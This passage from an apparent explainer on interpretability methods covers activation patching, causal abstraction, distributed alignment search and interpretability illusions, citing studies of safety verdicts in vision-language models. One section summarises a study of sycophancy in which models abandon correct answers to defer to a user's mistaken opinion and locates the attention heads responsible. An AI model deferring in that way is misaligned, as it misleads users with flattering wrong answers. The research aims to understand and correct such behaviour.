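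The opposite happens when two heads do the same job and either alone can produce the clean answer. Patching either head's clean state into the corrupted run restores the clean answer, so denoising identifies both. Corrupting one head in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still produces it. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment might conclude that neither head matters.

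Later layers can also compensate for a disabled component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which contribute little in an ordinary run but take over when another head fails. They cite a 2023 study of this "Hydra effect", in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, if a head adds 2 logits in favour of "invalid" and a researcher disables it, later components restore 1.4, and the measured effect is 0.6. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does little in an ordinary run.

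A large effect also needs careful interpretation. A state in a late layer already reflects everything that earlier layers added, so patching it in can restore the answer without using any of the components that produced it. This shows that the state is sufficient at that depth, but not where the computation took place. A patch may also restore the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

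### Sweeping the layers and positions

Repeating a patch at every layer and position maps where the difference between the two inputs affects the answer. Parts of this map are predictable for any model. If the inputs differ in one token, patching that token before the first layer removes the only difference, so recovery is 1. The last token is usually the same in both inputs, so patching it before the first layer has no effect. Patching at that position after the last layer gives a recovery of 1, because the state there determines the output. Recovery at the last position must therefore rise somewhere between the first and last layers whenever the two answers differ. The divergence layer, as measured by patching, is the layer where this recovery passes a stated threshold. Only the depth of that layer and the sharpness of the rise are informative.

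Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, made such maps for 45 short Python functions. Each function had one version whose names and comments matched the code, one with a misleading name or comment, and one with changed code but the original description. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict each function's output. In one pair, the description had "odd" in place of "even". In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery was high at that word in an early layer, then at a 0 in the code's test for even numbers, and finally at the last token in the final layers.

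Across all 720 runs, on models with 28 or 32 layers, recovery typically peaked around layer 2 at the changed words or code, around layers 10 to 11 at a few intermediate tokens, and around layers 23 to 26 at the last position. Median recovery was 1.01 at the changed part, 0.52 at the intermediate tokens and 1.00 at the last position. Half of the runs had at most one such intermediate token. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only sites with a recovery of at least 0.3. They also required a gap of at least 0.1 logits between the unpatched runs, because dividing by a tiny gap can make a trivial change look large.

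The intermediate result is the hardest to interpret. If the two runs prefer their own answers equally strongly, a patch that only erased the preference would score 0.5. The same sequence appeared whether the researchers had changed the description or the code, so it doesn't show that the models worked out what the code does. They often failed to do so when the description and the code disagreed. The share of correct predictions fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points in those cases, and up to 49% of a model's responses matched the misleading description.

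Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, found a similar shift from a connecting word to the last position. Llama-3-8B had to fill a blank with "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning." Swapping the state at "so" or "yet" in the early to middle layers changed the answer. Swapping the state at the last position had little effect in the lower layers and began to flip the answer around layer 15 of 32.

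### A critical layer for answers and opinions

The sycophancy study by Chen and colleagues included a control that helps interpret the layer where the answer appears. They started with a four-option science question that the model answers correctly, for example with option D, helium. One variant adds a user's opinion that the answer is B, hydrogen. The other adds no opinion but swaps the letters, so that helium becomes option B. The model changes its answer from D to B in both variants, deferring to the user in the first and correctly following the new labels in the second.

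They kept only questions on which the model followed every such swap and on which a stated opinion changed its answer. They then copied the last position's state from the original run into each variant, one layer at a time, and measured recovery using the logit difference between the two letters. They defined the critical layer as the last layer at which median recovery on the swapped variant stays below 0.1. This was layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 in Mistral-7B and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B.

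The choice of threshold makes little difference here, unlike in the gradual curves that many readouts give. Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers, because the median recovery is flat and close to zero before them and passes 0.66 within two layers afterwards. Taking the last layer at which no individual question reaches a recovery of 0.5 also gives layers 16, 17 and 27. Logit lens results are consistent with this in all three models, since the right answer's probability is still near chance at the critical layer and first exceeds 0.4 one layer later.

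So the critical layer is well established as the last layer before the answer appears at the final position, but it doesn't help distinguish a justified change of answer from an unjustified one. In Llama, the heads after layer 16 that mattered most when the letters changed also tended to matter most when the user gave an opinion, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of effects. Up to layer 16, the correlation was only 0.26. Some heads in these earlier layers mattered specifically when the user gave an opinion, and recovery in the opinion variant began to rise around layer 12.

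A few of these early heads have a large effect. In Llama, restoring the outputs of four of them reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because the test used only questions on which the opinion had always produced a sycophantic answer. The effect was spread across more heads in the other models, where restoring ten heads reduced the share to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

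When the user described hydrogen as the lightest element without naming it, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, so these heads were not just copying a letter or a word. When the user instead asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same, and several other heads appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Two kinds of pressure can therefore make a model change its answer through different heads.

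### Safety verdicts from a word and from an image

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layer at which a verdict reaches the last position in models that read both images and text. The models had to answer "Yes" if an image and a request were safe together and "No" if they were not. In 57 pairs of inputs, one word of the request changes. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. In another 60 pairs, the request stays the same and a small region of the image changes, as when a traffic light turns red.

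The researchers patched only pairs where a model judged both versions correctly, 160 in total across three models. They measured recovery in the probability of "Yes" and defined the handoff layer as the first layer at which patching the last position gives an average recovery above 0.5. They also patched a plain question about the same images, such as "Is the traffic light red?"

| Model | Layers in model | Handoff, changed word | Handoff, changed image region | Handoff, plain question about the image |
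|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

In every model, the changed word and the changed image region reach the last position within one layer of each other, at 54% to 70% of the model's depth. Average recovery jumps from between 0.01 and 0.03 before the handoff layer to between 0.91 and 0.96 from that layer on. In 153 of the 160 individual pairs, recovery passes 0.5 within one layer of the handoff layer.

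Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also checked for the main pitfalls. Measuring recovery in logit difference moved the handoff by at most one layer, and patching in the opposite direction moved it by at most two. Adding random noise to the image, instead of using the safe image, gave a much weaker contrast. It turned the verdict to "safe" at least once for only 28 of the 66 image pairs, but in those pairs the handoff again moved by at most two layers. The result also held in two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, where words and images arrived within two layers of each other.

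One experiment with Qwen moved the state at the last position only part of the way towards its value in the safe run. On the pairs with a changed word, moving it 25%, 50% and 75% of the way gave maximum recoveries of 0.13, 0.47 and 0.83, and a full swap gave 1.00. Recovery was therefore not proportional to the size of the change, partly because it was measured in probability. This illustrates a problem with the common shortcut of estimating the effect of a full swap from the effect of a small change.

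The shortcut is attribution patching, which Bhattacharyya and Wein use to rank connections between components, because patching each connection separately would take too long. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the measure in the unpatched run:

estimated effect = (state from other run − state in this run) · gradient

The gradient gives the effect of a very small change to each number in the state, and the formula assumes that this rate holds all the way to the other state. That assumption is likely to fail when the model performs a check. Shifting the model's calculated sum slightly away from 13 might not change the verdict, while replacing it with 16 might. Attribution patching could then give a low score to the connection that carries the sum. It is useful for choosing which connections to examine first, but the ones it selects and some of the ones it rejects need testing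 with real patches.

### Arriving at the answer position

Patching the last position tests only what that position holds, so the layer where recovery rises may not be the layer where the model decides. The last token is the same in both inputs, so its state can begin to differ only after an attention head has copied information from an earlier position. Bhattacharyya and Wein interpret the rise around layer 15 roughly as the model deciding, with middle layers consolidating the decision and later ones passing it on.

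A model could finish comparing the printed sum with its own sum in layer 8, at the position of the second 16. If no head copies the result to the last position until layer 17, recovery at the last position will stay near zero through layer 16, even though the comparison is already done.

In the safety study, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced how information reaches the last position by blocking attention between chosen positions. When they stopped the last position from attending to the changed word, at least 92% of the gap between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. When they stopped it from attending to the text after that word, in a group of layers around the handoff, 18% to 51% remained. The last position therefore gets most of its information indirectly, from text that took it from the changed word in earlier layers. Blocking both routes left 12% to 20%, so the direct route matters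 when the indirect one is blocked. Blocking one route at a time would have missed this redundancy.

The plain questions about images are further evidence that the handoff layer marks where an answer reaches the last position. Answering them requires no judgment about safety, yet the answers arrive at about the same depth. The layer seems to reflect how these models move answers in general.

The handoff layer also doesn't show whether a verdict depended on the image or only on the wording. Without any image, the three models still correctly judged 23, 16 and 10 of the 57 pairs with a changed word, presumably because some requests sound dangerous by themselves. When the researchers kept only pairs that the model misjudged both without an image and with a plain grey one, the handoff layers were still 45, 19 and 26.

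High recovery at an earlier position means that later layers can produce the verdict from what is there, which could be raw evidence or a finished judgment, so it doesn't locate the evaluation either. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues describe a position as carrying the verdict when patching it gives high recovery. By that definition, the word "beyond" carries the verdict before the first layer has run, when the model has not evaluated anything.

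Moving the state into a different context can distinguish these. Chen and colleagues copied the outputs of the early heads into an unrelated trivia question. This raised the probability of the wrong answer the user had suggested for the original question, but only about a fifth as much as copying the outputs of the later heads did. So the early heads seem to carry mainly a pointer to whatever the user named, which the later heads turn into an answer. In this case, the information reaches the last position around layer 12, and the model resolves it there several layers later.

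The safety verdict seems to be in a more finished form when it arrives. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues averaged the difference between safe and unsafe states over the pairs with changed images, and added this average to the last position in the pairs with changed words. From within one layer of the handoff, it changed the verdict, although the new pairs had different content. It also did not simply represent the word "Yes". When they reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe, adding the original difference still pushed the verdict towards safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs tested in Qwen and 45 of 47 in Gemma. These models had therefore probably worked out whether the combination was safe by the handoff layer, and turned the result into a word later. (InternVL3 followed the reversed instruction too rarely to test.)

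Their study of failures also points to earlier layers. In 61 of 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it had correctly answered the plain question about the hazard. In most of these cases, the information had changed the image positions as usual but had barely reached the text that follows. The researchers strengthened the attention from that text to the image tokens that pushed most strongly towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards when done in the layers up to about the handoff, but only one when done in later layers.

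### Separating a mismatch from an answer

Swapping a head's state between two inputs with different answers doesn't show whether the head carries the answer or the reason for it. In Jane's problem, swapping the state of a head that registers a mismatch would move the verdict in the same direction as swapping the state of a head that carries the word "invalid". *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes a way to tell such heads apart.

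Their stories are versions of a classic test of whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for the truck on Juniper Lane if she saw it move, and on Elm Avenue if she didn't. The researchers patched attention heads one at a time at the last position, using three kinds of story pair.

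| What differs | Story supplying the head's output | Story receiving it | Answer if the head carries what differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice's belief is out of date | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, seen (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| The answer | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Juniper to Elm, unseen (answer: Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, unseen (answer: Elm) | Elm to Juniper, seen (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

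In the top row of the table, both stories have the same answer, so copying a head that carries "Elm" changes nothing. Copying a head that carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date should make the model choose Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the receiving story. Juniper Lane was not the right answer to either story, so a head can't produce it by copying the answer across.

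In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the heads with strong effects on the pairs that changed Alice's belief status were mainly in layers 29 to 35. The heads with strong effects on the pairs that changed the answer were mainly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects on these two kinds of pair had a correlation of only 0.21. When both changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, and the correlation between these sums and the measured effects was 0.98. In Gemma-2-27B, the two groups of heads appeared in the same order by depth, and the correlation between summed and measured effects was 0.99. A researcher who used only the pairs in which both changed would have found the two groups together and could have mistaken them for a single mechanism.

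The earlier heads also respond to things other than beliefs. Sahin and colleagues replaced Alice with a photograph taken before or after the truck moved, and then used Python code in which one list is either an independent copy of another or a second name for it. The pattern of effects across heads in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. They also added the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date cases to the outputs of 22 of these heads. On the belief stories, the average difference from photographs moved the logit difference by 23.2 more than a random direction of the same size, and the one from code moved it by 15.6 more. The average difference from the belief stories themselves moved it by 20.9.

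The link from the earlier heads to the answer is less complete. The researchers added a direction representing a false belief just before the main answer heads, in stories where Alice's belief was true. The answer heads shifted their attention from the truck's current location to its old one, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%. Subtracting the direction in false-belief stories shifted attention the other way, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as with control directions. Restoring the answer heads' original queries undid 21% of the change in logit difference in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief ones, so attention is only one of the ways this signal affects the answer.

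The claim that the earlier heads compare two things is also less certain. The truck moves in every story, so the model can tell whether Alice's belief is out of date from whether she saw the move, without comparing Elm Avenue with Juniper Lane. In the code, the presence of ".copy()" gives the same information. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the regular structure of their prompts leaves room for template strategies, though these would have to be abstract enough to cover stories, photographs and code. A stricter test would include stories in which Alice misses the move but the truck later returns to its original place, so missing the move would no longer imply a false belief.

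A similar experiment could use Jane's problem. A researcher could ask "Does this solution contain a mistake?" about the solution with 16 twice and "Is this solution correct?" about the correct one, so that the right answer to both is "yes". Copying the output of a head that carries the word "yes" from one run to the other would change nothing, while copying the output of a head that registers the mistake should change the answer to "no". A head that carries the wording of the question would have the same effect, so the experiment would also need pairs in which only the question changes. Even then, it would only identify a head that registers the mistake, and the researcher would still have to find out whether an earlier layer had added 5 and 8.

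## Why several algorithms can fit the same network

A researcher who suspects that a model adds 5 and 8 before it judges Jane's solution can write that procedure as a short algorithm and test it against the network. Causal abstraction is a standard for this test. The researcher matches each of the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as the correct sum, to part of the network's state. They then replace one variable's value with the value it has on a second input, make the corresponding swap in the network, and let both computations finish. If the outputs agree after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

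The swap inside the network is ordinary activation patching. The algorithm adds a prediction for every patch, including patches that shouldn't change the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the predictions and the results doesn't alone show where the network stores each variable, so a stricter "constructive" version also requires a separate group of units for each variable.

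### Scoring two algorithms on three bits

Jane's problem can shrink until each number is a single bit. Let c be the right total, p the printed sum and f the final answer, each 0 or 1. A solution is valid if all three are equal. Two different algorithms compute this:

- Total-first: check whether p equals c, check whether f equals c, and accept if both do.
- Match-first: check whether p equals c, check whether p equals f, and accept if both do.

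The algorithms give the same verdict on all eight inputs, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. One example network has two hidden units. Unit 1 is on when p equals c, unit 2 is on when f equals c, and the output is "valid" when both are on. A researcher runs the network on a valid solution (c = 1, p = 1, f = 1) and replaces unit 2's value with the value it takes on a solution where both printed numbers are wrong (c = 1, p = 0, f = 0).

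| | Value taken from the wrong solution | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Total-first | f does not equal c | invalid |
| Match-first | p equals f | valid |
| Network, unit 2 | off | invalid |

On this pair the network agrees with total-first and disagrees with match-first. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree after the swap:

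IIA = pairs with the same output / pairs tested

Eight inputs give 64 ordered pairs. Total-first agrees with the network on all 64, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. Match-first disagrees with the network whenever the receiving solution has a correct printed sum and the other solution has an incorrect one. This happens in 16 pairs, so its IIA is 0.75. If the researcher had taken replacement values only from solutions with a correct printed sum, both algorithms would have scored 1.

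Match-first can also reach 1 on all 64 pairs if the researcher describes the network's state by unit 1 and whether the two units are alike, rather than by unit 1 and unit 2. With bits, the units are alike exactly when p equals f. Swapping this new variable and translating back into units reproduces match-first's output every time, although the network itself is unchanged. No linear map, meaning a combination of rotating, stretching and shearing, can do this relabelling. Whether match-first fits therefore depends on which relabellings the researcher allows.

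*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar case with four inputs. The task is to determine whether the first pair and the last pair either both match or both differ. One circuit checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Another checks the first pair but doesn't use the result, and computes the whole answer from all four inputs at once. A relabelling turns one circuit into the other, even though most people would deny that they work in the same way.

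### Learning which direction to swap

Researchers can't ban relabelling, because trained networks seldom keep a variable in its own units. Geiger and a different group of co-authors trained a small network on the task with two pairs and found no set of units that matched the variables of the obvious algorithm. They found the variables after rotating the layer's coordinates so that each new axis was a weighted mix of units.

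Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the swap, which can be written as

new state = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base)

Here h_base is the state in the run under test, h_source is the state from the other input, and R is the rotation. The network's weights stay fixed while R is trained. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines what the network should answer after the swap, and gradient descent adjusts R so that the network gives that answer. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

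A probe learns to predict a label, whereas DAS learns to change the model's output, which is harder to do by accident. But DAS is still trained to match the algorithm the researcher hypothesized. Gradient descent selects for any direction that makes the network behave like that algorithm, whether or not the network normally uses that direction for the purpose.

### Every explanation of a very small network

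*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network passes when the tests are strict enough. It used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In one study, researchers looked for circuits, subsets of a network that reproduce its behaviour when run alone. They found 85 that matched the full network's output on every input. To interpret each circuit, they split every neuron's activations into "on" and "off" and assigned the neuron a logic gate consistent with the neurons feeding into it. This gave 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate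 variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, meaning that replacing those neurons' activations with ones from other inputs always had the effect on the output that the algorithm predicted. There were 159 ways of matching the algorithms' variables to neurons that achieved this score.

The larger number is less alarming than it looks. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Some differ in the cutoff between on and off. Others use the same cutoff but assign different gates to the same neuron. In one such case, the gates would act differently only if one earlier neuron signalled that both inputs were on while another signalled that neither was. No input produces that combination. Copying a neuron's activation from a run on one input into a run on another could produce it, but this way of counting interpretations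 doesn't involve such swaps.

The search for algorithms does use swaps, and far fewer explanations pass. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four aligned perfectly with that network, in 12 placements. All four combine "both inputs are on" with "at least one is on". Two of them differ only in where the negations go, and the other two add a redundant step. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations, but someone who believed the wrong one would not be badly misled. The placements matter more to anyone tracing a decision. For two of the formulas, a variable could be in either of two neurons, and the other two formulas had four placements each.

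Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the counts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

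These are still toy networks, and a language model must use its neurons for far more tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of the specific groups of neurons that such an analysis would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Borderline decisions may therefore be the hardest to trace to a single mechanism.

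### When any algorithm fits any network

The relabelling that rescued match-first was mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens with no limit on the alignment map, the reversible function that relabels the state before the swap. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then reach perfect agreement with any network that meets five conditions:

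1. The possible inputs are countable. Finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The first two conditions mean that a state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can recover the input from the state, run the algorithm on it, and record the value of the algorithm's variable in a separate coordinate. In Jane's problem, the map itself could add 5 and 8. After a swap, the coordinates together determine the answer the algorithm would give. The third condition guarantees that some state produces this answer, and the map can translate the coordinates back to that state. The fourth condition lets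 the algorithm's steps follow one another through the layers, and the fifth makes the algorithm and network give the same answer when nobody intervenes.

One can dispute the theorem's conditions. Sutter and colleagues show that the second condition almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, but only if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies. A more practical objection is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists. Constructing one might require perfect knowledge of the network, and training might never find it.

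Their experiments show that training often finds such a map. They used a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With rotations, agreement with the obvious algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, but with a non-linear map (itself a ten-layer network), it was close to perfect at every layer. So the depth at which a variable seems to disappear can depend on the map. A non-linear map even reached an IIA above 0.8 on an untrained network with random weights. It failed on one algorithm, which copies the first input and does the rest in one step. IIA stayed around 0.5 there, which Sutter and colleagues think happened because the map was too small.

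A further experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement between the algorithm and the model at every stage, including before training began.

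### Allowing only simple maps

The usual response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 1 only after full training, as one would hope if the method detects a learned algorithm. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The restriction will also hide any variable that a model stores non-linearly.

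Even a linear map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a made-up grammar rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model follows this rule. But a model's state may contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping a "gender" variable changes the verb. This "parasite feature" passes the test even though the model itself never connects the two directions. Unlike a dormant pathway, it can use a verb-changing direction that is active on ordinary inputs.

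They found such features in two models. Pythia-1B could be made to follow the invented rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, which tracks whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and gives 91, while adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found it.

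Two further tests counted against the carry feature. In the first, the researchers moved the model's state around the plane of those two coordinates and watched the answer. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 when the state moved along the other. For subject-verb agreement, where the feature was genuine, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. In the second test, the researchers deleted the plane, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. This is strong evidence that the model ignores the plane, but not proof, because other components might have compensated. It also doesn't show whether Llama represents the carry in some other form.

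The same thing could happen with Jane's apples. Suppose a model rejects a solution only when its two printed numbers disagree. The model's state might still contain one direction that separates true sums from false ones, and it must contain another that pushes the output towards "invalid". A linear map that joined these directions would look like a variable for "the sum is false". Swapping that variable's value would flip the verdict, just as it would if the model checked the sum, even though the model does no such check without the intervention.

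### Testing on new inputs and preferring simpler explanations

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by working out two relations and comparing them, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. If the explanation fails for arrows, it applies at most to shapes and faces. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered prompts, such as when a question about prices switches from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

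This standard catches some false alignments. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, agreement was low. But the perfect scores on random models also came from held-out sentences, so testing on new inputs of the same kind was not enough. For Jane's problem, the test inputs would have to include the solution that prints 16 twice.

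Failure on new inputs is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition, training on 1,024 pairs of problems. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. Scores were also low on the pairs used to choose the best map, at 3.1% and 9.4%. These results rule out the map it tested, but the model could still store the carry elsewhere or in another form.

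Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where two research teams gave inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Among the qualities they recommend is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this quality if small edits to it can't improve

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

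An alignment map that handles each input as a special case would score badly on simplicity if the map's own complexity counts. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that simplicity can mean the number of things assumed in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks.

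When the question is whether a model checks a sum and the evidence fits both accounts, a preference for simplicity will favour the surface cue. Comparing two printed numbers is simpler than adding 5 and 8 and comparing both printed numbers with the result. That preference is a sensible default for someone about to rely on the model's verdicts, but it isn't evidence about what the model does.

### Necessary but not sufficient

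Many of these researchers would keep using causal abstraction but draw weaker conclusions from it. *Parasite Features* calls matching an algorithm under intervention necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) takes the same position. Geiger and colleagues use the word "implement" more broadly. In their view, even a strange relabelling gives the researcher real control over the network, so it can count as an implementation in a minimal sense, but it may explain very little.

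This is the most defensible of the replies, and it treats a high IIA as initial evidence. A researcher who finds a variable for the correct sum would still need to trace how it arose and test whether deleting it stops the model from catching false sums. Researchers haven't agreed on a set of tests that would together be sufficient. Even calling a high IIA necessary needs a qualification, because the carry variable failed with rotations but passed with a slightly larger class of maps. A low score is evidence against a proposed check only if the chosen maps could have represented that check.

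### Counting equivalent explanations as one

Some of the explanations that fit the same network may be one explanation in different forms. In Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own set of competing circuits and found that they were not interchangeable, so researchers have to measure equivalence case by case.

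Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models without specifying either algorithm, they make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a variant's internal states are more similar to those of the model it came from than to those of the other model. Their score, congruity, is near 1 when a variant is equally likely to be more similar to either model, and near 0 when it is always more similar to the one it came from.

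One test of congruity used transformers built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers implemented six hand-written algorithms, four that sort and two that count, with 100 variants of each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. When language models completed a sentence with the right name, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve this task differently.

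How much two algorithms can differ and still count as the same depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues observe that steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. Someone who only wants to know whether a model detects false sums could treat total-first and match-first as the same, since they always give the same verdict. A model that only compares the printed numbers belongs in a different class. Congruity could help sort models into these classes, but it shows only that two models work alike. A researcher would need a reference model already known to check its input to conclude that either one does.

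## Tests on networks where the mechanism is known

Researchers who design a network themselves, or add a known part to an existing one, can compare a method's results with what they built. Ordinary models don't allow this check because their mechanisms aren't known in advance. When a patch changes an ordinary model's answer from "valid" to "invalid", it may have worked through the computation that normally produces the verdict, or it may have activated a different one. Researchers can also apply the method to a network with random weights, where it should find no learned mechanism.

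### A route the network never uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The network returns its input, x, through the unit h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ has a large output weight, but it is dormant because its value is 0 for every input.

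Suppose x is 1 in the run under test and 5 in the other run. A patch can replace a single unit, or it can replace the state only along a direction, which is a weighted mix of units. For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

new state = old state + (v · other state − v · old state) v

Makelov and colleagues chose the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

| Patched part | New state | Output |
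|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂. Patching along the mix spreads that difference over both units and adds 2 to each. The dormant unit, h₂, then contributes 2 · 2 = 4 to the output, which rises from 1 to 5. We would expect the same result if the mix carried x, but no input activates h₂, so the network never uses this route.

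Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence names two people and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model has to supply the other name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads from layer 9 onwards use this to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction inside it using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction to swap. Swapping the activations along that direction reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, but patching all of the MLP's activations increased it by 8%.

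Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the MLP direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, and the reduction in logit difference fell to 13.5%. A direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a comparable removal. They concluded that the residual direction was faithful to the model's computation and that the MLP direction was an illusion.

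They expect such illusions to be common. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on its output, and a direction among them could easily differ between the two inputs. There will also nearly always be a direction that can push the output the right way. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so that effect can't have come from anything the MLP had learned.

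### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had proposed DAS, rejected that conclusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a direction can carry real information even if later weights don't use part of it, because a network's states usually vary in many directions that don't affect the next step.

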